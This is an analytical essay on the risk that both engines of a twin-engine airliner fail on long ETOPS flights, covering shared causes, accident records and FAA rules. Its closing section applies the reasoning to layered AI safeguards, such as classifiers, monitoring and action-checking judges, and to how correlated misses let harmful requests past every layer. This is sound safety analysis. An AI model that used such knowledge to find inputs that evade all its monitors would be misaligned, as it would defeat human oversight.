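In an article about the American working group's ETOPS report, the trade publication Defense Daily printed Pierre Sprey's estimate of the effect of shared causes. It calls Sprey a statistical expert. He used 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours and a three-hour diversion, and the article assumes eight-hour flights. Assuming independent failures, he put the probability of losing both engines at 1.92 in 100 million, which agrees with the earlier calculation for the example aircraft.

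He then supposed that one shutdown in 1,000 had a cause that affected both engines. The article gives the new probability as 32.019 in a million, or 1,668 times the independent figure. The same inputs give a much smaller answer:

- chance of a first shutdown on the flight: 2 × 0.00002 × 8 = 0.00032, or 320 in a million
- one in 1,000 of those: 0.32 in a million
- independent double failures: 0.0192 in a million
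- total: 0.339 in a million, or about 18 times the independent figure

The printed result fits a shared fraction of one in ten. A tenth of 320 in a million is 32 in a million, and adding the independent 0.0192 in a million gives 32.019 in a million. Dividing that by 0.0192 in a million gives 1,668. These match both printed figures to the last digit, so the calculation almost certainly used one in ten, and either Sprey or the article misstated the share.

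A share of one in ten is also hard to believe. The article estimates that a fleet making 1,000 ETOPS flights a day, with 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, has about one shutdown a week. If one in ten of those shutdowns stopped both engines, an ETOPS flight would lose all engine power about every nine weeks. At one in 1,000, this would happen about once every 17 years.

The article also presents both probabilities as rates per hour of engine operation, but they are probabilities per eight-hour flight. Dividing the corrected total by eight gives 42 double failures per billion flight hours. The article describes 1.92 in 100 million as the chance that the second engine stops during the diversion, but that figure is the chance of losing both engines on one flight. The chance that the second engine stops during the diversion is six in 100,000.

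The main criticism still holds after these corrections. At 42 per billion flight hours, the risk is 18 times higher than the independent estimate and far above the "extremely improbable" level of one per billion. Even a share of one in 10,000 would multiply the estimate by 2.7. However, the article gives no evidence for any particular share. It describes two twin-engine aircraft that lost power on both engines in 2001, but two cases chosen because they happened cannot establish a rate.

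Defense Daily itself points out that correlated failures threaten a four-engine Boeing 747 or Airbus A340 as much as a twin, so the criticism is not specifically an argument against twins.

The article raises two related objections. One is that the shutdown rate leaves out engines that crews throttle back to idle after a warning instead of shutting down, so the article suggests tracking a second rate that includes them. EASA asks manufacturers to list every case in which a crew reduced thrust below the normal level, but it does not include those cases in the shutdown rate. If one problem forced a crew to idle both engines, the aircraft would have almost no thrust, yet neither engine would count as a failure in the calculation.

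The other objection is that an engine failure and a cargo fire may not be independent. The working group allowed designers to assume that an aircraft with a cargo fire would still have all its engines, because it considered a fire combined with a failed engine less likely than extremely improbable. But a bursting engine can throw hot metal into the hold and start a fire. The working group acknowledged this elsewhere in its report, adding that the debris would also pierce the hold's lining and let the fire-suppressing gas escape, so more gas could not guarantee protection. That is a good reason not to carry more gas, but it does not make the two failures independent.

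### The regulators' answer

EASA's target of three in a billion applies only to independent causes, and regulators do not claim that the calculation covers shared ones. The FAA treats a critical loss of thrust as one of several risks on long flights, alongside failures of other systems during a diversion. Both regulators rely on separate rules to prevent shared causes, such as the FAA's precautions against "common cause human error" when mechanics work on both engines (*Air carrier certification and operations*).

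They can also argue that a diversion limit is the wrong way to guard against most shared causes of engine failure, because an aircraft can take on bad fuel before a short flight as easily as before a long one.

This division of work is reasonable, but only one part of it is quantified. For all design and operational causes together, EASA requires only an "acceptably low risk" of losing significant thrust. Its overall safety target of 300 fatal accidents per billion flight hours gives some idea of how much risk is left for the rest. If every double failure were fatal, a β of one in 1,000 would produce 40 fatal accidents per billion hours at 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours. A β of 1%, near the bottom of the nuclear range, would produce 400, more than the whole target. At the shutdown rate of 0.004 in Boeing's data, the same 1% would produce 80, more than 800 times the independent risk for those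 engines.

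## What has actually stopped both engines

Airliners have lost power on both engines many times, almost always from a shared cause such as empty tanks, ice or birds. The fullest count is in the FAA's *3rd Technical Report On Propulsion System and Auxiliary Power Unit* (2017), the survey that recorded 334 turbofan shutdowns in 2012. A committee from the FAA and the aerospace industry compiled the report, which covers Western-built airliners from 2001 to 2012.

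### Counts of multiple-engine power loss

The committee counted 125 cases of power loss on more than one engine in 313.5 million flights by aircraft with high-bypass turbofans, the large-fan engines on almost all modern airliners. Twenty-two were severe, meaning they involved at least a forced landing, the loss of the aircraft, or a serious injury or death.

| Cause | Cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
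| Birds | 29 | 4 |
| Ice, hail and other environmental causes | 24 | 4 |
| Maintenance | 2 | 1 |
| Other or unknown | 50 | 6 |
| Contaminated fuel | 8 | 1 |
| Mismanaged fuel | 6 | 0 |
| Fuel exhaustion | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 125 | 22 |

The total of 125 overstates how often every engine stopped. It includes brief losses of thrust from which the engines recovered, and cases in which a four-engine jet lost only two. It also counts at least one flight twice, because the committee listed it under two headings. On that flight, a crew in training cut off the fuel to both engines while experimenting with the switches. The 22 severe cases are a better guide for twins, which account for 21 of them.

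The figure in the maintenance row is probably too low. The committee did not set out to record maintenance errors, and it put two double flameouts involving worn throttle mechanisms under "other".

To compare these counts with the formula, we need flight hours. The engines ran for 1.23 billion hours. With an average of two engines each, the aircraft flew about 617 million hours, so the rate of severe cases was about 36 per billion flight hours.

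The severe cases were 2,000 times as frequent as the independent double failures the formula predicts. The 334 shutdowns in 2012 imply a rate of about 0.003 per 1,000 engine hours, if that year's flying was close to the average for the period. With a one-hour diversion, 2r²t is 0.018 per billion flight hours, so a fleet this size would have one independent double failure in about 1,100 years.

The counts also give a rough value for the shared fraction, β. At 334 shutdowns a year, the fleet had about 4,000 in twelve years, with one severe multiple power loss for every 180 shutdowns. That puts β at about 0.6%, slightly below the nuclear industry's figures and about 90 times the break-even share of one in 17,000 for the example aircraft.

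This figure is too high for an aircraft in mid-ocean. Most of the severe cases happened during take-off, descent or landing, when aircraft hit birds and crews low on fuel run out of it. In some cases the engines kept running but gave too little thrust, so neither engine would count as a shutdown.

Newer data on the FAA's *Engines and Propellers* page cover engine fires and burst disks, so the 2017 count of power losses is still the latest.

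### Two unrelated failures on one aircraft

There is no well-documented case of an ETOPS flight losing both engines to unrelated faults, but the people who have said so most plainly worked for Boeing. Two Boeing managers, Lars Andersen and Chester Ekstrand, wrote in *Boeing's 777 Will Be Tops When It Comes To Etops* (The Seattle Times, 1993) that no twin-engine jetliner had ever had an accident caused by the shutdown of one engine and the later loss of the other. Heinzerling said much the same about independent shutdowns almost 20 years later, when he described Boeing's risk calculator.

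As worded, the 1993 statement was wrong. In January 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of British Midland flight 92, a Boeing 737, and the crew shut down the right engine by mistake. The damaged engine then failed on the approach to East Midlands Airport, and the crash killed 47 people. The narrower claim about unrelated faults still holds, because the crew shut down the healthy engine in response to the first failure.

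Andersen and Ekstrand also reported that in more than 312,000 flights by 767s, only 15 aircraft had an engine shutdown during the ETOPS part of the flight, and all landed safely. This is weak evidence about the risk of a second failure, because even if each of the 15 had flown for three hours on an engine with a shutdown rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, the chance of any second failure would have been about one in 1,100.

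The FAA survey is better evidence because it covers far more flying. It summarizes 21 severe cases on twins, and none of the summaries describes two unrelated faults, although a couple are too brief to rule that out.

The committee called two double failures "independent", but both were on aircraft with more than two engines. A four-engine jet lost one engine just after take-off and another at 600 feet, then crashed and killed two people on the ground. On an older three-engine jet, two turbines failed five or six seconds apart during the climb.

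The second pair of failures were very unlikely to be independent in the sense the formula requires. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance that either remaining engine stops within six seconds of the first is about one in 15 million. Even for engines a thousand times worse, it would be one in 15,000. The committee described the engines as poorly maintained and highly deteriorated, which is a likelier explanation than coincidence. The faults may have been mechanically separate, but the engines' shared history made both likely to fail when the crew demanded high thrust.

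In a case closer to the sequence the formula describes, the crew of a four-engine jet shut down one engine in cruise, later shut down another after a vibration warning, and diverted. Such double shutdowns should be six times as common on a four-engine aircraft as on a twin, because any of four engines can fail first and any of three can fail second, compared with two and then one on a twin.

A propeller twin may have lost both engines to independent failures. During an approach, its crew shut down the left engine because of low oil pressure and climbed away to try again. The right engine then stopped by itself, and the aircraft landed in a field. The survey gives no cause for either failure, so a common fault is also possible.

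### Crews that stopped a working engine

Other pilots have made the same mistake as those on flight 92. In February 2015, one engine of a TransAsia ATR 72, a twin-engine propeller plane, lost thrust just after take-off from Taipei. The pilots shut down the working engine, and 43 people died. The FAA survey also includes a crash that killed 102 people, in which a twin-engine jet lost one engine at take-off while the other had been pulled back to idle for unexplained reasons.

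In another case, the crew of a twin-engine propeller aircraft shut down one engine because of a false fire warning. The warning continued, so they shut down the other too, and the aircraft crashed. Boeing's calculator assumes that no crew would shut down its last engine over a doubtful warning. That may be fair for an airliner over an ocean, where the crew has hours to think, but it is not true of every crew.

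Making engines more reliable reduces this risk only in proportion to the shutdown rate, by giving crews fewer first failures to mishandle.

### Fuel

All six fuel-exhaustion cases in the survey were severe because a crew cannot restart an engine without fuel. The most important for ETOPS is Air Transat flight 236, an Airbus A330 flying from Toronto to Lisbon in August 2001 with 306 people on board.

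Portuguese investigators found that mechanics had fitted mismatched parts while replacing the right engine a few days earlier. A fuel line rubbed against a hydraulic line and cracked nearly four hours into the flight. The crew saw that the right wing held less fuel than the left and opened a valve to balance the tanks, which fed fuel from the left wing into the leak. The right engine stopped first and the left one 13 minutes later, about 75 miles from an airport in the Azores. The aircraft glided there and landed.

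The left engine was certain to stop because the tanks were almost empty, but a shutdown rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours would have put its chance of stopping in those 13 minutes at about one in 230,000. The leak alone need not have stopped both engines. It became a shared cause only when the crew connected the two sides of the fuel system.

When the FAA wrote its 2007 rule, it discussed this flight and the Air Canada 767 that ran out of fuel in 1983. It called both crews' safe landings "extremely lucky" and thought the same thing could have happened to a U.S. airline.

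British Airways flight 38 lost thrust with fuel still in its tanks. In January 2008, the Boeing 777 was about two miles from Heathrow, arriving from Beijing, when one engine and then the other stopped responding to demands for more thrust. It landed short of the runway, and all 152 people on board survived. British investigators concluded that ice had built up from water in the fuel during the long, cold flight, then broken loose and restricted the flow through a heat exchanger on each engine.

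Ice in the fuel system reduced thrust in both engines of British Airways Flight 38, a 777, in January 2008. Neither engine shut down, so the event would not add to the 777's shutdown rate. In November 2008, similar ice reduced the thrust of one engine on a Delta 777 over Montana while the other ran normally. The same hazard can therefore cause a single or a double failure, so β for fuel ice is between zero and one.

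### Maintenance

Eastern Air Lines flight 855 shows how one repeated mistake can disable three engines. Before the Lockheed TriStar left Miami for Nassau in May 1983, mechanics checked a magnetic detector that collects metal particles from the oil in each engine. They refitted all three detectors without their rubber seals, and oil leaked from every engine.

The crew shut down the first engine because of low oil pressure and turned back. The other two stopped within about 20 minutes of the first warning. After gliding for five minutes, the crew restarted the first engine and landed at Miami with 172 people on board. American investigators blamed the mechanics for not following procedures and the airline's management for not dealing with earlier cases of the same mistake.

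The precautionary shutdown saved the aircraft because it left one engine with enough oil to run again, but it would still count toward the engine type's IFSD rate.

In February 1995 a British Midland 737 lost oil from both engines while climbing out of East Midlands Airport. Engineers had inspected the engines with a borescope, a thin optical probe, and had not put the covers back, according to FlightGlobal. The crew landed safely at Luton.

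In December 1999 a Malaysia Airlines 777 bound for Auckland had low oil pressure in both engines. Sources disagree about when this happened. Defense Daily says the oil loss happened hours into the flight and uses it to dispute the American working group's view that maintenance mistakes tend to appear early. But Aviation Week's *MAS 777 In Near Disaster With Problems In Both Engines* says the pilot saw warnings immediately after take-off and turned back to Kuala Lumpur. Aviation Week's *Malaysia Airlines* also puts the problem after take-off, and adds that the airline blamed a "maintenance oversight" and that neither engine shut down.

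If Aviation Week is right, the case supports the working group, because all three oil losses appeared early enough for the crew to land nearby. Air Transat 236 is a better counterexample, because a mistake made during an engine change didn't cause a leak until days later, almost four hours into a flight.

Maintenance also contributed to the crash of a Dana Air MD-83 at Lagos in June 2012, which killed 159 people. Nigerian investigators found faults in the fuel lines of both engines. One engine lost power well before the other, and the crew continued toward Lagos when they could have diverted. A diversion limit is meant to reduce the chance that the second engine fails before the plane can land, but it helps only if the crew diverts after the first failure.

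### Birds, weather and corrosion

Birds caused the best-known double failure. In January 2009 US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of Canada geese about two minutes after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust at once. The crew landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. American investigators found that each engine had taken in large birds. Neither engine had any defect that its maintenance or shutdown record could have revealed.

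Bird strikes are mostly a danger near the ground, but volcanic ash can stop engines at cruising altitude. In June 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into ash from an Indonesian volcano and lost all four engines. The crew glided for about ten minutes before restarting them and landing at Jakarta. Having four engines gave no protection, because all of them flew through the same cloud.

Some environmental causes act before the flight begins. The FAA survey describes a twin-engine aircraft that was parked outside overnight in a sandstorm. At 200 feet after take-off, both engines began to surge, meaning the airflow through them repeatedly broke down. Sand had blocked the cooling holes in both turbines.

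In February 2024 Hop-A-Jet flight 823, a Challenger 604 business jet, lost both engines on its approach to Naples, Florida, and crashed on a highway. Both pilots died, and the other three people on board survived. In its final report, issued in April 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that corrosion had affected the moving vanes that control airflow in both compressors, causing both engines to stall at almost the same time.

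The low oil pressure warnings came one second apart. If the engines failed independently, at a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours each, the chance of the second failing within a second of the first would be about one in 180 million. But the two engines had almost identical histories. Workers had installed both new on the same day in 2004, and both often sat in salty coastal air while the aircraft was parked.

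About 25 days before the crash, both engines had accelerated abnormally slowly during starting. Mechanics began the manufacturer's checks but, after the engines started normally the next day, stopped before a test that might have revealed the problem. The aircraft then made 33 flights without incident. A count of shutdowns would not have shown a problem with either engine during that time.

### Two recent crashes

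The causes of two recent crashes are less settled. On June 12, 2025, Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground.

Indian investigators said in their preliminary report a month later that the two fuel control switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff" about a second apart, just after the aircraft left the ground. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. Someone moved the switches back within seconds and the engines began to restart, but the aircraft was too low to recover.

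The preliminary report did not establish why the switches moved. Pilots' groups have objected to suggestions that one of the pilots moved them deliberately, and have asked for a closer look at the aircraft's electrical system. A deliberate act or an electrical fault would each be a shared cause, so the dispute does not change how this crash bears on the formula. Preventing a similar crash does depend on which explanation is right, because better engines would not have helped in either case.

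In the other crash, on June 16, 2026, a NetJets Citation business jet flying from Mexico to Austin came down on a highway in Laredo, Texas, killing one person and injuring six. According to ABC News' *Both engines flamed out before small jet crashed in June on highway* (2026), the crew noticed an unusual vibration early in the flight but continued after talking to company staff.

Near the border, the pilots received a low fuel pressure warning, then other warnings, and asked to divert to Laredo. They also reported a generator failure and a low fuel level. On the final approach, the right engine flamed out, and the left followed moments later. Video showed fire flaring around the aircraft twice before it came down about a mile from the airport.

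These details come from the NTSB's preliminary report of July 10, and the agency does not assign a cause at that stage. The warnings suggest a problem with the fuel supply, but they do not show whether fuel leaked, failed to reach the engines or ran out. The vibration may or may not be connected.

### When high thrust endangers the remaining engine

In April 2018 the FAA reduced the maximum diversion time from 330 minutes to 140 for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines, because a diversion could damage the engine that was still running.

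At high thrust and at particular temperatures and altitudes, some of the compressor blades in these engines could vibrate at their natural frequency and eventually crack. After one engine stopped, the other might have to run in those conditions for hours, possibly with blades that had already begun to crack.

No 787 lost both engines in this way, but the case violates two of the formula's assumptions. EASA doubles the shutdown rate at maximum continuous thrust for every engine type, but a design fault can make the true multiplier much larger for one type. The formula also treats every hour of a diversion as equally risky, whereas a growing crack makes each hour more dangerous than the last.

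Under the simple formula 2kr²t, where k is the multiplier for extra load, cutting t from 330 minutes to 140 would offset only about a 2.4-fold increase in k. The shorter limit helps more if the danger grows with time at high thrust. A diversion limit therefore works better against this fault than against most shared causes.

### Which cases happened far from an airport

Of the main cases, only Air Transat 236 lost its engines on a remote part of an ETOPS route.

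| Flight | Where the engines lost power | Time between first and last loss |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern 855 (1983) | Between Miami and Nassau | About 20 minutes |
| Malaysia Airlines 777 (1999) | Near Kuala Lumpur, after take-off | Both kept running |
| Air Transat 236 (2001) | Over the Atlantic, approaching the Azores | 13 minutes |
| British Airways 38 (2008) | On approach to Heathrow | Seconds |
| US Airways 1549 (2009) | Climbing from LaGuardia | Almost none |
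| Hop-A-Jet 823 (2024) | On approach to Naples, Florida | About a second |
| Air India 171 (2025) | Just after take-off | About a second |
| NetJets Citation (2026) | On approach to Laredo | Moments |

A United Airlines 767 also briefly lost both engines in March 2001, while climbing out of Hawaii on its way to California. The crew restarted them and returned, according to Defense Daily. This was an ETOPS route too, but the aircraft was still close to its departure airport.

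A single case cannot establish a rate for ETOPS flights. If there were a thousand eight-hour ETOPS flights a day, they would have flown about 35 million hours from 2001 to 2012. One complete loss of power in that time is a rate of 29 per billion flight hours, but the 95% confidence interval is 0.7 to 160. The low end is below EASA's target of three per billion, which covers only independent causes, and the high end is more than 50 times that target.

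The larger fleet cannot confirm the formula either. Even if none of the severe cases in the FAA survey came from independent faults, the survey's 617 million flight hours would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about five per billion flight hours. That limit is still higher than EASA's target, and most of those hours were on short flights that would have needed only a short diversion.

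The record gives much stronger evidence that shared causes matter more than independent failures do. At least 19 of the 21 severe cases on twins had an apparent shared cause, including fuel, birds, ice, sand and crew actions. This would be very unlikely if independent failures were anywhere near as common as shared ones.

A count of past accidents is of limited use for predicting the next one. After each accident, engineers and regulators try to remove its cause, so an old count includes hazards that have since become rarer. It also leaves out hazards that nobody has yet recognised. Before January 2008, for example, it would have included no case of fuel ice stopping both engines of a 777.

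## Rules that keep the two engines' failures separate

Multiplying shutdown rates gives the right risk only if the engines fail independently, so regulators also set rules to stop a single mistake or fault from affecting both.

The risk model behind the 2007 American rule has no term for a cause shared by both engines. It multiplies the length of the route by the average diversion distance and the square of the engine failure rate. According to the FAA's 2003 proposal, the advisory group that drafted the rule combined this model with a safety analysis of the aircraft's systems and an assessment of the planned operation. In its 2008 guidance, the FAA says it has never allowed longer diversions based on engine reliability alone. EASA warns that an airline's maintenance practices can invalidate findings made when the aircraft was certified.

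### Working on both engines at one visit

The FAA described repeated maintenance mistakes as "the greatest threat to long-range operational safety" in these aircraft. Since 1982 it had recorded ten multiple-engine failures caused by maintenance errors.

The 2007 rule therefore forbids an airline to work on more than one "ETOPS significant system" during the same visit if bad work could make such a system fail. These systems include the engines and anything else whose failure could endanger an ETOPS flight. The FAA expects airlines to plan routine work to avoid this overlap. If something unforeseen makes it necessary, either a different technician must do each job, or one technician must do both under the direct supervision of a second qualified person. Either way, a qualified person must then test the work on the ground, and in flight if the airline's procedures require it.

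Servicing the two engines at separate visits helps because the aircraft flies in between. If a mechanic leaves a seal off one engine, the oil leak will probably appear before anyone works on the other.

The benefit of a second technician depends on how alike the two people's mistakes are. For example, a technician might get a job wrong once in 1,000 times and, after making a mistake on one engine, repeat it on the other engine half the time.

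| Who does the work | How often both engines have the same mistake |
|---|---|
| One technician | 1 visit in 2,000 |
| Two technicians, where the second repeats the first's mistake one time in ten | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two technicians whose mistakes are independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If both technicians learned the job from the same misleading manual, the second row is more realistic than the third. The tests then matter about as much as the change of technician. A test that caught nine in ten of these double mistakes would reduce the figure in the second row to one in 100,000.

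FedEx, KLM and the International Air Transport Association (IATA) told the FAA that the limits were unnecessary because manufacturers' maintenance planning documents already covered the problem. The FAA replied that those documents might not list every ETOPS significant system. FedEx also pointed out that airlines already had a second person inspect certain critical work. The FAA accepted this as one way to check double work, but not as sufficient by itself, because a visual inspection may not reveal every mistake.

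The limits do not help if an airline installs parts from the same bad batch on the two engines in different months. They would not have prevented the loss of power on Air Transat 236 either, because the mechanics made their mistake on only one engine. The rule also requires airlines to control which parts go onto ETOPS aircraft, including parts borrowed from other companies, and that requirement is more relevant to that flight.

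### The exemption for three and four engines

The advisory group wanted similar standards for all long-range aircraft. Its chair, Tim Gallagher, wrote to Flight International that the aim was to prevent diversions "in all operations, not just those of twins". The 2003 proposal would have extended the ETOPS maintenance programme to aircraft with three or four engines.

The FAA dropped that requirement after airlines objected to the cost. It still believed every operator would benefit, but decided that reliable engines and the extra redundancy gave enough protection against a critical loss of thrust.

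That argument is good for independent failures but weak for repeated maintenance mistakes. On Eastern flight 855, mechanics left the seals off all three engines, and having a third engine helped only because the crew had shut one down before its oil ran out. The FAA may still have been right about the cost, but redundancy does not solve the problem that the dual-maintenance limits address.

### Checks after repairs and between flights

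After work on an ETOPS significant system, an airline must verify that the repair succeeded. The FAA allows it to do so on a passenger flight if it completes the check by the ETOPS entry point, where a twin first goes more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport. Airports are therefore still nearby during the check. This works well for mistakes that cause trouble early, but it would not have caught the fuel leak on Air Transat 236, which began nearly four hours after take-off.

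Oil monitoring can reveal slower problems, such as leaks developing in both engines, before either engine runs dry. Before each ETOPS flight, mechanics check the oil level and the rate of consumption. The airline compares the amount added with the running average to spot a sudden increase. This monitoring cannot reveal a mistake made since the last flight, because the engine has not used any oil since then.

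Engine-condition monitoring deals mainly with the extra load on the remaining engine after the other shuts down. An engine can run normally in cruise and still be too worn to hold maximum continuous thrust for three hours without overheating. Airlines must track each engine's condition closely enough to know that it could complete a long diversion within its temperature and rotor-speed limits. The manufacturer's procedures must also allow for the air and electrical power the aircraft would draw from that engine. Monitoring does not protect against a bird strike or a sudden loss of fuel.

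The FAA requires engines for newly approved ETOPS types to have an oil tank designed not to lose a hazardous amount of oil if someone fits the cap incorrectly, which is a common mistake. A mechanic can then make this mistake on both engines without stopping either.

European regulators, FedEx, KLM and IATA wanted this requirement to cover all new engines, because a badly fitted oil cap would probably cause trouble early in a flight, before the ETOPS part began. The FAA limited it to ETOPS because it had not evaluated the wider change. It also argued that nobody could predict how fast every badly fitted cap would leak, so an engine might run out of oil at the farthest point from an airport.

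### Keeping fuel available to both engines

Pumps in the tanks normally push fuel to the engines. If those pumps stop, each engine must draw fuel by suction, which can make the engine unstable or damage its own pump. Earlier American rules required manufacturers to show only that an airplane could fly safely for five minutes without normal electrical power, long enough for the crew to restore power to the pumps.

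The FAA knew of at least one engine pump that had failed on a test stand during suction feeding. If the pumps on both engines had the same weakness, losing the tank pumps could stop both engines. The 2007 rule therefore requires fuel to reach the engines at the necessary pressure and flow throughout the longest diversion, even after any failure that is not extremely improbable.

Boeing objected that this was stricter than the advisory group had intended. It wanted manufacturers to consider only failures of the pumps' power supply, and argued that extra pumps would add complexity without benefit. The FAA said it had raised the standard deliberately, but it let manufacturers use suction feeding if they showed the engines could run safely that way for the whole diversion.

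For approvals beyond 180 minutes, one pump in each main tank and either a crossfeed valve or some other means of moving fuel must also have a source of electricity separate from the aircraft's three required sources. This reduces dependence on a shared electrical system. A crossfeed valve lets one side's tanks supply the other side's engine, so it also links the two sides. The Air Transat crew used the crossfeed to send fuel from the side that wasn't leaking into the leak on the other side.

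To guard against that danger, the rule requires a low-fuel alert. The alert must warn the crew when usable fuel falls below what the flight needs to reach its destination, while enough remains for a diversion, and it must account for leaks and mistaken transfers. Dassault argued that training and procedures would work as well, partly because crews could make mistakes when setting up the alert before the flight. The FAA replied that procedures alone might not catch a major leak or a loading error.

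The alert can prevent both engines from running out of fuel, but it cannot detect contaminated fuel or ice in the fuel lines. For approvals of up to 180 minutes, the FAA also exempted some twins from the alert requirement and from the new requirements for fuel pressure and oil tanks. The exemption applied to twins that already had a type certificate, or whose manufacturers had applied for one, when the rule took effect in February 2007.

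### Investigating each shutdown

An airline must report every unplanned shutdown on its ETOPS aircraft to the FAA within 72 hours, however low its average rate. It must then find the cause and propose a correction that the FAA accepts. United and Continental complained that three days was too short to find a cause, but the deadline applies only to the first report.

The airline must also report fuel leaks, unexpected thrust changes and engines that do not respond properly. These reports can reveal a problem that reduces thrust on both engines but does not raise the shutdown rate. For types approved without service experience, manufacturers must also report precautionary thrust reductions. This requirement partly answers Defense Daily's complaint that crews can idle an engine without the event appearing in the statistics.

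Manufacturers can rely more on average shutdown rates. The 2003 proposal would have required them to correct every known cause of a shutdown before receiving approval based on service experience. Boeing and General Electric objected that some causes remain unknown and that even very reliable engines occasionally fail. In the final rule, the FAA waived the requirement for fleets whose shutdown rate already meets the limit for approvals of 180 minutes or more, but kept the power to order a correction for any cause it considers unsafe. Even so, the waiver makes more sense for independent faults than for shared ones, because a rare shared cause can be dangerous without noticeably raising the average.

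General Electric similarly told the FAA that a fleet's overall reliability could hide a group of aircraft with unreliable parts from other suppliers, and that such parts could also undermine engine test results. The company had a commercial interest in discouraging the use of competitors' parts, but its statistical argument is sound.

Suppose 95% of a fleet's aircraft have 0.005 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, and the other 5%, which have poor parts in both engines, have 0.1. The fleet average is 0.00975, just within the limit of 0.01 for diversions beyond 180 minutes. For aircraft always three hours from an airport, that average implies 0.57 double failures per billion flight hours. The true figure is 3.1 for the whole fleet and 60 for the aircraft with poor parts.

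The FAA rejected General Electric's request for further rules because replacement parts must meet the same airworthiness standards as the originals. It said it would monitor service records for problems. This monitoring could identify a bad part after several failures, but it does not make the fleet average a better guide to where the risk lies.

### The 3,000-cycle engine test

To get approval without service experience, a manufacturer must show that the engine is unlikely to have serious hidden faults. The FAA introduced this route, called early ETOPS, with the Boeing 777. The engine's design must deal with problems that caused shutdowns in the manufacturer's other relevant engines approved over the previous ten years. One engine must then complete a long endurance test.

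The test includes at least 3,000 simulated flights, each with take-off, climb, cruise, descent and landing thrust. Engineers unbalance the rotors so that the engine vibrates strongly, in most cases at 90% or more of the level at which an airline would have to do maintenance. They also run the main high-speed rotor through its normal range in steps of 60 revolutions per minute, with at least three million vibrations at each step. At 10,000 revolutions per minute, with one vibration per turn, a step takes five hours, which gives any part that shakes badly at that speed time to crack.

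The test includes three evenly spaced simulated diversions at maximum continuous thrust, each as long as the longest diversion the manufacturer wants approved. The last must come within the final 100 flights, so it shows whether a worn engine can sustain a diversion alone.

The diversions are too short to confirm the shutdown rate assumed for the remaining engine. For a 180-minute approval, completing all three diversions without a failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates more than 8,000 times the rate EASA's formula uses for the example aircraft.

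The inspection afterwards is more informative because an engine can complete every simulated flight and still have a problem. Engineers take the engine apart and look for wear that could cause a shutdown before an airline's normal checks would find it. If they find any, the manufacturer must change the design, maintenance or operating procedures before approval. The FAA (2003) had proposed adding inspections of this kind to the 777's test requirements.

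European regulators thought the 2007 test requirements were too detailed and wanted to put them in guidance, so that manufacturers could adapt the test to each engine. The FAA kept them in the rule because it feared that optional tests would be less demanding.

The test addresses the extra load on the remaining engine, but it runs only one engine, so it cannot show whether two would fail together. It can also miss a design fault shared by every engine of the type, because the rule specifies rotor speeds and vibration but not air temperature or altitude. The blades in the Rolls-Royce Trent 1000, for example, vibrated dangerously only at particular combinations of thrust, temperature and altitude.

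A separate flight test covers some of the conditions that both engines share. The aircraft must repeatedly stand in humid and bad weather and then make long flights at cruising altitude. The FAA explained that water trapped in the thin pressure lines of engine controls had often frozen on long flights and caused engine problems. Boeing wanted the rule to mention only high humidity, but the FAA also wanted manufacturers to test in rain, snow or extreme cold when they occurred.

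### Evidence that the rules reduced shared failures

FlightGlobal's *Plans face criticism from all over world* reports that crash victims' families, Airbus and British pilots opposed the rules proposed in 2003, and that the European JAA found many of the proposal's claims about the performance of twin-engine aircraft imprecise.

The best evidence for the ETOPS programme is the fall in shutdown rates. The FAA reports that since ETOPS began in 1985, better designs and maintenance have brought rates down to 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours or lower, at most half the rate it had previously considered the best achievable. But nearly all shutdowns involve only one engine, so the rate could halve without any change in failures that affect both engines.

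The ten multiple-engine failures the FAA cites show that maintenance errors can stop more than one engine, but not that the limits on double work reduced such failures. The FAA does not give their dates or say how many involved aircraft already under those limits. The limits were also ETOPS policy before 2007, so comparing the years before and after the 2007 rule would largely compare periods with the same practice.

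Ten failures in about 25 years is a rate of roughly five in twelve years. The FAA's later engine survey lists only two multiple-engine power losses from maintenance between 2001 and 2012. The two counts are not really comparable, because the survey was not designed to record maintenance errors. Even if they were comparable and the rate had not changed, chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in seven. Air traffic also grew, which would make a real improvement look smaller.

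A better study would compare the shared fraction, β, between aircraft that follow the rules and similar aircraft that do not. If β were 0.6%, as the survey suggests for severe power losses, the study would need about 7,800 shutdowns in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.3%. At the survey's 334 shutdowns a year, collecting both groups would take 47 years. Measuring the effect on maintenance errors alone would take far longer, because they caused only one of the 22 severe cases.

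The case for most of these rules therefore depends on how they work, which is easier to check for some rules than for others. An engineer can fit an oil cap badly on purpose and measure how much oil escapes, but it is much harder to find out how often a second technician with the same training and manual would have repeated the first one's mistake.

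## Applying the calculation to layered AI safeguards

AI developers also use several layers of safeguards, counting on one to work when another fails. A company that runs a language model, an AI system that answers written requests, usually trains it to refuse harmful requests and filters both requests and answers. It may also have software or people review conversations afterwards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists four protections against chemical and biological weapons: real-time classifiers (programs trained to recognise dangerous content), offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses.

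The usual reason for stacking layers is that their miss rates multiply if they fail independently. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied layers that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent takes them. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and an AI judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, 1.4% would get past both.

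### Two versions of the calculation

A safeguard can stop working, for example because somebody switched it off by mistake, or it can work normally and misjudge a request. Engine shutdowns resemble only the first kind of failure, so the formula 2r²t applies directly to outages but not to misjudged requests.

| Engine calculation | Outage version | Per-request version |
|---|---|---|
| An engine stops | A layer stops working, unnoticed at first | A layer lets a harmful request through |
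| Shutdown rate r, per engine hour | Outages per hour for each layer | Share of harmful requests the layer misses, m |
| Diversion time t | Hours until staff restore the layer or stop the service | None |
| Factor of 2, because either engine may fail first | The same | None, because both layers judge the same request |
| Shared fraction β | Share of first outages whose cause also disables the other layer | Requests that both layers find hard |
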